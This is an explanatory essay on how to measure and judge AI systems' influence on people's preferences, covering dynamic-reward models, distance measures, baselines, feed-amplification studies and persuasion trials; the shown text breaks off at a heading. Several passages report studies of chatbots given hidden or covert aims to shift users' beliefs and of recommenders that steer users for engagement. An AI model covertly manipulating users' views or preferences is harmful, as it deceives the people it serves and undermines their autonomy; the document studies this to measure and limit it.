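# How to score AI influence on what people want, and how to justify the choice of score

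## What it means for an AI system to change what someone wants

Much of the AI that people use every day is meant to give them what they want. A recommender picks the next video or post, an assistant answers questions and gives advice, and a companion keeps up a conversation. Months of use can also change what people want, in small ways, such as a taste for a new kind of video, or in larger ones, such as new political priorities or a reliance on the companion itself. Research on AI influence over preferences tries to describe these changes precisely enough to score them. A designer, a regulator or the user has to judge how much a system changed what a person wants, and then whether that change was acceptable.

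It is hard to say how far an AI system has changed what someone wants. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that paid active US users to spend about seven weeks of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed. One feed was chronological and showed posts from the accounts they followed. The other was the platform's algorithmic feed, which adds and reorders posts. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 3.7 points more likely to follow a conservative account. Their party allegiance did not detectably change. Users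 who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable effects.

Turning the algorithm on had a political effect on people who started without it, but turning it off had almost no effect on people who already had it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to people continuing to follow accounts they started following under the algorithm. These figures don't show whether the shift was good. A user who now ranks immigration higher may feel better informed, but two months earlier the same user might have called the feed propaganda, and both opinions are the user's own.

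### Wants, beliefs, moods and behaviour

A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher, and a belief is what they take to be true. A commuter who switches from the bus to the train after hearing about delays has a new belief and new behaviour, but the same preference for arriving on time. The X results mix preferences, beliefs and behaviour. Following an account is behaviour. Ranking crime above other issues looks like a preference, though that ranking could also change because someone has come to believe that crime is rising.

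In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) model how people and AI systems interact, treating preferences and beliefs as separate variables. They also split preferences into layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A recommender might change how much someone wants to watch short videos without changing anything that person would call a value, and a score that combines the layers would not distinguish between these kinds of change.

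People can want something more while liking it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a language model on weekdays for four weeks. They made the model more or less relationship-seeking by editing its internal activations. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, participants grew sadder about ending their conversations, and the increase was steeper the more relationship-seeking the model was. Their intentions to seek AI companionship in future also rose. An evaluator who measured only enjoyment would have seen the effect fade and missed the growing attachment. The evidence on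 attachment needs some care, since sadness at a goodbye is only a proxy for wanting, and much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model.

Changes in what someone wants may be harder to notice than changes in their beliefs or actions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, distinguishes distortion of a user's picture of reality, value judgments and actions. It documents people who acted on false beliefs that the AI had validated, for instance by ending relationships or filing documents, and people who sent messages drafted by the AI and regretted it afterwards ("it wasn't me"). It found no case in which a distortion of value judgments had demonstrably taken hold. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the method depends on users recognizing the harm, and someone whose values have drifted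 may not see any.

AI developers rarely get to observe preferences on their own. They typically give a system a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each action or outcome, and they often estimate it from what people click, choose or approve. The usual statistical assumption, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticize, goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. It holds that the probability of a choice c grows exponentially with the utility that the person expects from it:

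P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. Suppose a user faces two headlines and clicks the misleading one four times in five. With β at 1, the model estimates that headline's utility to the user as about 1.39 units higher than the other's (the natural logarithm of four). The model allows only for random errors. If the user clicked because the headline promised something the article did not contain, the model treats that false expectation as a want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's errors are systematic, and that adding a list of known biases to the model helps only to the extent that the list is complete.

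The same problem shapes the main formal work on influence. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give examples in which current techniques would infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that someone who had sworn off donuts prefers to eat one. They therefore use the term *cognitive state* for everything in a person's mind that affects their ratings, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. They concede that a corrected belief, or a full stomach after breakfast, should generally not count as a change of reward, but they see no reliable way to filter out such cases, so their framework can register a change of reward when nobody's wants have changed.

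### A model in which the person can change

Researchers usually describe a system that makes decisions step by step as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function gives the step a number. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which its designers add up the rewards, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. The reward function stays fixed throughout. This assumption is convenient but plainly wrong for a system that talks to the same person for a year. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in personalized assistants, which optimize for the preferences they have currently inferred.

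Carroll and colleagues relax it with the *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP. In this model the person's cognitive state can change from step to step, and the AI's actions can change it. In notation a DR-MDP is

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of world states, Θ the set of cognitive states the person could reach, A the set of actions, and T the probabilities of moving to each next world state and cognitive state. R_θ is the reward function that goes with cognitive state θ.

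In their simplest example, an AI system can either show a user called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state. Showing him the content puts him in an influenced state, in which he is a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates the two actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
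| Rating by Bob in his influenced state | −100 | 100 |
| Bob's state at the next step | natural | influenced |

Each row of the table covers every step, including steps at which Bob is in the other state, so the numbers are not simply his feelings at the time. Natural Bob gives −100 to showing the content even to a future Bob who has become a conspiracy theorist and would enjoy it. Influenced Bob wants the content to keep coming even if he were to lose interest in it. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that someone might plausibly give if a researcher asked them, in each state of mind, to rate every possible event.

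Carroll and colleagues argue that replacing the two reward functions with a single one that takes Bob's state of mind as an input, as an ordinary decision process would allow, does not remove the difficulty. If the single function always uses the rating of whichever Bob exists at that step, its designer has decided that Bob's current self has sole authority over that step, which is a substantive and contestable position. Otherwise, the designer still has to choose which ratings go into it. Keeping the two reward functions separate makes that choice visible.

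### Influence as a difference from inaction

A change in Bob is not yet influence on Bob, since people change without any help from AI. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare two courses of events. One is the sequence of cognitive states that a person would go through under the *inaction policy*, the policy of always doing nothing. They call the probability distribution over such sequences the natural reward evolution. The other is the distribution under the policy in question. A policy π influences the person's reward function if the two differ:

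P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Under inaction, Bob stays in his natural state at every step. If a policy shows him conspiracy content at the first step and then leaves him alone, he spends one step in the influenced state and then returns to his natural state. The two sequences of states differ, so the policy influenced him, even though he ends up where he began.

Because the definition compares a person with how they would have changed without the system's action, not with how they started, keeping someone the same can be influence. If a teenager would have outgrown a taste for prank videos by spring, a recommender that sustains that taste has influenced the teenager, even though a before-and-after survey would show no change. Influence also doesn't require intention. A system that picks its actions at random, with no goal that concerns the user, influences the user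 whenever those actions lead to different cognitive states from inaction. If every available policy leads to the same distribution as inaction, Carroll and colleagues call the person's reward function uninfluenceable, and no choice of policy can count as influence.

The definition also gives only a yes-or-no answer. To say that one policy influences Bob more than another, an evaluator must add a way to measure the distance between the two distributions. The definition also requires "doing nothing" to have a clear meaning. Bob's example stipulates one, but a news feed has to show posts in some order. Researchers have compared feeds with a chronological order, with random recommendations and with no platform at all, and they haven't agreed on which comparison is fair. The X experiment shows that the choice of comparison can determine the finding.

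### Measuring a change and judging it

Any score of AI influence requires choosing what to measure (preferences, beliefs, choices, or reward functions that blend them) and a *baseline*, the course the person would have taken under some comparison condition. A score that also rates the result as good or bad requires choosing whose preferences to judge it by. For Bob, that means deciding how much weight to give each row of the table.

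An *influence measure* describes how a person changed without judging whether the change was good. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) uses one, a belief-shift score that runs from −100 to +100. The quantity measured is a belief, and the baseline is the person's own answer before reading an AI's response. The score is positive if the person moved towards the AI's stance and negative if they moved away. Equal shifts towards a true claim and a false one get the same score, as they should in a measure of influence alone.

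An *influence objective* ranks policies. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, it is a function that assigns a number to each complete course of events, including every action and cognitive state along the way. The best policy is the one with the highest expected number. That policy will cause some changes in a person and avoid others, so anyone who adopts an objective takes a view on which changes are acceptable, even if they don't mean to.

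A measure of influence is easy to confuse with an objective, partly because it becomes one as soon as somebody optimizes it. Suppose a designer measures how far users have moved from the baseline and subtracts the result from the system's reward. This penalizes all movement, including the changes users wanted. People use tutors and therapy chatbots in the hope of changing, and a therapy chatbot with an influence score of zero would be a failure by most standards. Low influence is a defensible aim for some systems, but it needs a justification beyond the measure itself.

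### When no policy is best for every version of a person

The two versions of Bob disagree about what the AI should do. If the AI shows conspiracy content at k steps over a horizon of ten, adding up the top row of the table gives natural Bob's score for the whole course of events, which is 100 − 110k. Influenced Bob's score is 200k − 1,000.

| Times the AI shows the content, out of ten | Total by natural Bob's ratings | Total by influenced Bob's ratings |
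|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −1,000 |
| 5 | −450 | 0 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Each extra showing of the content lowers the reward by 110 for natural Bob and raises it by 200 for influenced Bob. Natural Bob's only best policy is therefore never to show it, influenced Bob's is always to show it, and any mixture is worse for each of them than his best policy. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

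Ambiguity about what the AI ought to do is separate from influence. If influenced Bob also rated doing nothing above the content, like a smoker who wishes he had never started, inaction would be best by both rows. Showing him the content would still influence him, but what the AI ought to do would be clear. The ambiguity comes from the particular numbers, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge.

The definition does not require comparing the numbers in one row with those in the other. It therefore does not need to settle whether influenced Bob's 100 stands for more satisfaction than natural Bob's 10, a question that philosophers and economists have argued over for decades. Multiplying or dividing the whole influenced row by a thousand would not change either Bob's best policy. The definition does assume that adding up ratings step by step is a sensible way to value a stretch of someone's life,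 which some philosophers reject.

The judgment that influenced Bob's ratings should count for less has to come from outside the model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that siding with natural Bob is intuitive. Influenced Bob exists only because the AI made him, so his approval looks like a product of the thing he is approving. But this intuition comes from knowing that the content is conspiracy theories, and that fact is not in the payoffs or the transitions between states.

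## Measuring distance from the preferences people would have had

An evaluator can measure how far an AI system has moved Bob from the preferences he would otherwise have had without first deciding which version of Bob is right. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for recommenders. Before deploying a recommender, a company would predict how the system would change its users' preferences. The company would then compare the predicted changes with changes it considers safe, and train the recommender to stay close to the safe ones. The researchers, several of whom later helped introduce the DR-MDP, tested the method only on simulated users.

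### Predicting a shift before deployment

The method represents each item of content as a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences at step t as a list of the same length, u_t. The value the user gets from the item, which Carroll and colleagues call engagement, is x·u_t, the sum of the products of matching entries. In their experiments, items and preferences are points on a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for an item that matches the user's taste exactly and −1 for its opposite.

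At each step the recommender shows a slate, meaning a selection of items, and the user picks one. To infer preferences from these picks, Carroll and colleagues use the Boltzmann rule, adjusted for how common each item is in the slate:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · exp(β · x·u_t)

Suppose a user gets engagement of 1 from cooking videos and 0 from football, and β is 1. If the slate is half cooking and half football, the user picks cooking about 73% of the time. If the slate is nine-tenths football, the user picks cooking only about 23% of the time, with the same taste. Adjusting for the mix of videos on the slate keeps a football-heavy feed from biasing the estimate of the user's taste toward football.

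Carroll and colleagues next train a neural network on records of past slates and picks to learn how preferences change. From a user's history, the network produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice rule combines that distribution with the next slate to predict the next pick, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the picks users made.

To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the designers use the network to simulate how users would respond to it. The new recommender produces a slate, the network simulates a user's pick, and the designers add both to the history from which the network estimates the user's next preferences. Averaging many runs gives a forecast. A forecast that starts today leaves out any effect the old recommender has already had on people, so a second network estimates users' initial preferences from their later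 behaviour. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

All of this depends on the choice rule. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that clicks mostly record fast, emotional reactions, because these are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments. If that is right, the method tracks drift in people's reactions and reports it as drift in what they want. Carroll and colleagues tested a choice rule with the wrong values of β, and the estimates remained nearly as good as the best attainable. But the formula itself was still correct in that test, so the result doesn't show that people's choices reveal what they want.

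### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues list some preference changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. The first and cruder safe shift is no change, which means comparing with the user's initial preferences, u_0. The second is the natural preference shift, which would ideally be how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substitute a user whose recommender picks slates at random.

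They then define the distance between the user's preferences and the safe ones as

D = Σ_t E[ x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe ]

where x_t is the item the user picked. Suppose a recommender has turned someone into a devotee of extreme diets who gets engagement of 0.9 from each diet video. If the same person would have rated those videos at −0.2 after a random feed, each pick adds 1.1 to the distance.

In training, the designers subtract both distances from engagement. Engagement also appears inside each distance, so the terms combine. If each distance has a weight of one third, the quantity to maximize at each step is

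⅓ · (x_t·u_t + x_t·u_0 + x_t·u_t^random)

Carroll and colleagues used these equal weights. The apparent penalty on movement therefore scores each item by giving equal weight to the preferences of three versions of the user: the current one, the initial one and the one a random feed would have produced.

The same vote works for Bob if inaction replaces the random feed, which makes both safe versions natural Bob. If the AI shows him conspiracy content at all ten steps, Bob as he is at each step rates one showing −100 and the other nine 100 each, for a total of 800. Inaction would score 100, so a system without the penalty converts him. Natural Bob rates the ten showings at −1,000 in total, and this counts twice because he is both safe versions. The three totals add up to −1,200, against 300 for inaction, so the penalized system leaves Bob alone.

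This protection depends on the size of influenced Bob's numbers. If they were ten times larger, always showing the content would score 6,900 and the penalized system would convert him. Unlike the test for normative ambiguity, the penalty compares the two rows of Bob's table. In the 2022 experiments, no version of a user could dominate this way because engagement never exceeds 1 per step.

### Results with simulated users

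The simulated users began with tastes clustered around 130° on the circle. At each step they drifted towards tastes they expected their feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. The researchers also made users choose more consistently in two regions, near 80° and, much more strongly, near 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it had an incentive to move users towards 270°. Carroll and colleagues say they built in this incentive on purpose, and that not every real setting will have it.

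They trained the network on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories. They then compared two recommenders, each trained with and without the penalty. The myopic recommender maximizes engagement at the next step only, while the long-horizon one is trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximize total engagement. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs, computed from the users' true preferences.

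| Engagement with the picked items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement but scored worst on every other measure. It moved users into one narrow region of the circle, where they picked items that, on balance, they would have disliked if their feed had been random. The myopic recommender, which doesn't plan ahead, pushed users the same way, but not as far.

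The penalty brought the long-horizon recommender much closer to both safe shifts but reduced its engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. With the penalty, the picked items scored 6.21 by users' initial preferences and 5.28 by their preferences at the time, so the distance D from the initial preferences is −0.93. A true distance can't be negative. D measures how much better the recommender suits the changed user than the unchanged one, which can differ from how far apart their preferences are.

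A company would not know its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the exercise with the learned network. They used it to score the long-horizon recommenders and, in half the cases, to stand in for users during training.

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained on the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
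| Unpenalized, trained on the learned network | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned network | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly separate penalized from unpenalized systems, which is the comparison a designer most needs. The absolute numbers are less reliable, and for the worst system the estimate is more than double the true value. For the unpenalized system trained on the simulated users, the network estimated engagement under the preferences users would have had with a random feed at 2.05, when it was −1.09, so content they would have disliked looked like content they would have liked. Someone choosing between two recommenders could use such estimates, but a regulator enforcing a fixed limit could be badly misled. The test was also fairly easy, since half of the training histories came from a recommender that behaved like the random one most of the time.

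No one seems to have since tested the whole method on real users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) takes the most similar approach. The researchers fitted a six-parameter model to the retweets of Italian Twitter users from 2018 to 2022, with separate parameters for what the platform showed and how users responded. The model described the next month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, in every month except March 2020, when Covid-19 reached Italy. They then simulated a switch to a chronological feed, which spread users' attention over more accounts and reduced the separation between audiences. The model is evidence that researchers can fit such simulations to real platforms, but its output is retweets, not preferences. It also assumes that users retweet only politicians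 and news outlets they retweeted the month before, so it could not show anyone acquiring a new taste.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) studies preferences using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, scores how difficult it is for users to change their preferences, so it addresses a kind of influence that a before-and-after distance would miss. Rystrøm warns that the measure may not capture this difficulty.

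### Choosing a distance

D is one of many possible distances, and Carroll and colleagues say that others could replace it. D compares the two sets of preferences only on items the user picked, so it would miss the change if a feed gradually put someone off a subject and they then never chose it.

Kanwal and Tran, who propose a cap on total influence, suggest choosing a distance that suits how the model represents preferences. For a list of numbers, they suggest the Euclidean distance, which is the straight-line distance between two points. For a set of probabilities, such as how often someone would choose each kind of article, they suggest the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities each differ from their average, and it treats the categories as unrelated labels. The Wasserstein distance is the least work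 needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves, so it requires a defined distance between categories.

Distance measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Suppose a reader chooses among political articles graded from 1 (mild) to 5 (extreme), and would always choose grade 1 without a recommender. Under feed A, the reader chooses grade 2 half the time. Under feed B, the reader chooses grade 1 four times in five and grade 5 otherwise.

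| Distance from always choosing grade 1 | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, between the lists of probabilities | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Jensen-Shannon (in bits) | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Wasserstein | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Feed A has changed the reader more by the first two measures, because it altered more of the reader's choices, but feed B has changed the reader more by the Wasserstein distance, because it moved a fifth of the reader's choices four grades. The Euclidean result also depends on how the model represents the reader. If the model stored only the reader's average grade, which is 1.5 under feed A and 1.8 under feed B, the Euclidean distances would be 0.5 and 0.8, reversing the ranking.

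Both rankings are reasonable. An evaluator worried about extremism would want the Wasserstein distance, which requires deciding that grade 5 is four times as far from grade 1 as grade 2 is. Someone studying book genres may have no such scale. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) tracks readers' changing mixtures of genres with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which, like the related Jensen-Shannon divergence, ignores any ordering of the categories. It reports one reader's sharp turn away from children's books. That reader's children may have grown up, and no choice of distance can rule this out, because the score compares the reader's current preferences with their past ones, not with those they would have had without the recommender.

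Kanwal and Tran's formula can also miss influence because it averages over possible outcomes. It measures the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline. For example, a feed might be equally likely to push a centrist to the far left or the far right. If the model stores political preference as a position on a line, the expected position stays in the centre and the measured influence is zero.

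### Choosing a baseline

The baseline matters at least as much as the distance. Research on side effects, which tries to stop robots from disturbing their surroundings needlessly, faced the same choice earlier. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) treats the baseline and the distance as separate decisions and shows the problems with the obvious baselines. If the baseline is the starting state, the system is penalized for changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. A recommender scored this way would have a reason to keep the teenager on prank videos. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a system that keeps preferences fixed, which is why they added the natural shift.

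Comparison with a world in which the system does nothing avoids this but creates another incentive. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes how a system may collect its reward and then undo its work. In the side-effects example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. Under such a penalty, a tutoring system could do best by getting a pupil through the exam and then discouraging the pupil's new interest in the subject. A stepwise baseline removes this incentive by making the comparison at every step with what would happen if the system did nothing from that moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it partly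 for that reason.

Doing nothing may also be a poor baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that inaction is not always safe. A crisis chatbot that stopped replying would be an example. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline fails when a person is already on a harmful course, such as an addiction. For education they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. That seems reasonable, but the score would then measure departure from an accepted standard of influence, and somebody has to choose that standard. An AI tutor that left its pupil's preferences unchanged would be far from the baseline if a good teacher would have led the pupil to love algebra.

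A random feed also influences its users, because it passes on whatever mixture of content the platform holds, though it may seem more neutral than a tutor. Carroll and colleagues spread their simulated content evenly around the circle, which no real catalogue does, and the random feed still moved their users towards the region near 80°. They chose to trust this influence because no recommender was steering the feed.

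### Algorithmic amplification

Studies of real platforms have mostly used a chronological feed as the baseline. They measure how much more of some kind of content people see when an algorithm ranks their feed, a quantity known as algorithmic amplification. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used a control group of nearly two million accounts that Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left.

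A common objection is that a ranking algorithm may only reflect what users click on. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports the argument that, without a control for user behaviour, nobody can show that the algorithm amplifies anything. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, answer this objection by fixing the behaviour in advance. In November 2024 they ran 1,120 accounts on X, each operated by a language model playing one of 14 personas, and had every account browse both the algorithmic and the chronological feed.

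Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed, and their share was 23.3% higher in the algorithmic feed. The share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, 39.2%, but from a base of 3.9%, so their share rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The share of political posts rose by 14.2% from a base of 38%, or about 5.4 points. Whether the algorithm mainly amplifies toxicity or politics therefore depends on whether the analyst measures the relative change or the change in percentage points.

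*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality (2024)*, a two-week experiment with real users of the same platform, can seem to show the opposite. People on the chronological feed saw news from more extreme sources, and more news that matched their own politics, than people on the algorithmic feed. The two studies differ in their dates, users and measures (one classified posts, the other links to news sites). But both also compared the algorithm with a chronological feed, whose content depends entirely on what participants happened to follow.

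The algorithm influences which accounts people follow. Morosini and colleagues' personas chose whom to follow from X's own page of suggested accounts, so the platform's recommendations helped shape the baseline. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, users who switched to the algorithmic feed had followed enough new accounts after seven weeks that their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. An evaluator who compared one such user's algorithmic and chronological feeds would underestimate the algorithm's influence, because the chronological feed already reflects part of it.

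A chronological feed is also a ranking rule. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) models it as "last in, first out", where new messages displace older ones regardless of quality. This favors accounts that post constantly.

Removing the platform gives another answer. Gauthier and colleagues note that moving Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election had no detectable effect on their polarization, whereas deactivating people's Facebook accounts in 2018 reduced it. The years and participants differ, so the baseline may not explain the whole contrast. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow may explain part of it, since people still see posts from those accounts in a chronological feed but not after leaving the platform. Retailers have used other baselines. *A survey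 on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture seller Wayfair that compared personalized recommendations with a list of popular products, and another that compared several recommenders with no recommendations at all.

The most defensible baseline is probably an alternative that someone could choose. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, so a chronological feed is a sensible comparison for a regulator deciding whether that option helps. A parent deciding whether a child should have an account would need a different comparison. Amplification also measures only exposure. The personas in Morosini and colleagues' audit had fixed preferences by design, so the audit could measure what X served but not how anyone's preferences changed.

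### Helpful and harmful changes of the same size

Even with an agreed distance and baseline, the score ignores the direction of the change. Suppose, in the reverse of Bob's case, that an AI patiently talks another man out of conspiracy theories he would otherwise have kept believing. The Euclidean, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances are all the same in both directions, so the two men get equal scores. The distance that Carroll and colleagues use does not solve this problem either. The second man's safe preferences are those of a conspiracy theorist, so training would penalize the AI for going against them.

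Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalize some recommenders that do no harm. They defend the approach as cautious, because "we don't know what good shifts are" but a system that stays close to trusted shifts should not do too much damage. In their framework, a large distance is a reason to investigate a recommender, but calling the change harmful takes further evidence.

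Their simulation supports the case for caution. The unpenalized recommender moved users towards 270° because people there chose more predictably, regardless of whether they were better off. When a system has a strong incentive to change people that is unrelated to their good, a large change is unlikely to benefit them, and limiting the size of the change can prevent harm that nobody has yet learned to describe. The argument is much weaker for tutors and therapists, and for anyone whose preferences were already changing for the worse.

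## Measuring attitude change in randomized persuasion trials

To score a recommender, Carroll and colleagues had to simulate how its users' preferences would have developed without it. Researchers who study persuasion by chatbots can get this comparison from real people. They assign some participants at random to talk to an AI that argues for a position, assign the others to a control condition, and then ask everyone the same question. Since only chance separates the two groups, the control group's answers show how the first group would have answered, on average, if nobody had tried to persuade them. The standard score is the difference between the two averages:

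effect = (average answer after the persuasive conversation) − (average answer in the control group)

If the treatment group's agreement with a policy averages 63 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the control group's averages 50, the effect is 13 points. Most researchers also ask the same question before the treatment and adjust for the earlier answers, which makes the estimate more precise.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this score to compare AI systems with people. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

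| Persuader | Shift in agreement relative to the control group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash bonuses. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

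### Averages and individuals

An average can hide large changes. Suppose ten people rate from 0 to 100 how much they want conspiracy content in their feeds. Five of them, like Bob, start with little interest, and the other five start with a lot. All ten then talk to the same chatbot.

| | Rating before | Rating after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five people like Bob | 20 | 60 | +40 |
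| Each of the other five | 80 | 40 | −40 |
| Average of all ten | 50 | 50 | 0 |

If the chatbot group and the control group both average 50, the standard score is zero, even though the chatbot moved every person by 40 points, half up and half down. An evaluator who ignored the direction of each change would report an average change of 40.

These two figures also differ widely in PUPPET, a study of belief change reported in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants used a 0–100 slider to rate a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Ratings changed by an average of 15.7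 points regardless of direction. When changes in opposite directions offset each other, the average was 0.148 standard deviations, or about 3 points, and the median was close to zero.

The smaller number partly reflects the design, which mixed conversations with different aims. Participants whose AI had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. The larger number overstates the AI's influence, because people who set a slider twice rarely choose exactly the same value, and ignoring direction counts each of these random differences as a positive change. Researchers would need a group who answered twice without talking to an AI to subtract this random variation, and PUPPET had none. Random differences cancel in a signed average, which is a good reason to use one, but real changes in opposite directions cancel too.

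Researchers can prevent some of this cancelling by giving a positive score to movement towards whichever side the AI argued for. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The 3,160 US voters in their field experiment first used a custom chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, whenever a conversation offered an opening. Another 632 kept the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy, and the rest served as a control group. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36.

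People who had supported basic income heard arguments against it, and opponents heard arguments for it. The covert arguments moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters, a larger group, by 0.022. Averaging support for the policy across both groups would have nearly cancelled these opposite shifts, leaving an effect of about 0.007.

The figure of 0.034 also includes the 40% of the covert group whose chatbot never mentioned basic income. Including them is right for predicting what a company would achieve with such an instruction. To estimate the effect on people who did hear an argument, Velez and colleagues divided 0.034 by the share of people the instruction had reached, about half, and got 0.068. This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. Their brevity may explain more of it, since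 the covert chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open one.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, count the people whose views change instead of averaging ratings. If someone starts on the opposite side from the AI, they record whether the person crosses the midpoint of the scale, or "flips". If someone starts neutral or on the AI's side, they record whether the person's view strengthens. If the chatbot in the example had argued for conspiracy content, this method would count the five people like Bob as flipped, but would record the other five only as people whose interest did not strengthen. Some people in a control group also flip, so a flip does not prove that the AI moved that person. Because each person takes part in only one condition, a trial can compare groups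 but cannot measure the AI's effect on a particular individual.

### The question and the control group

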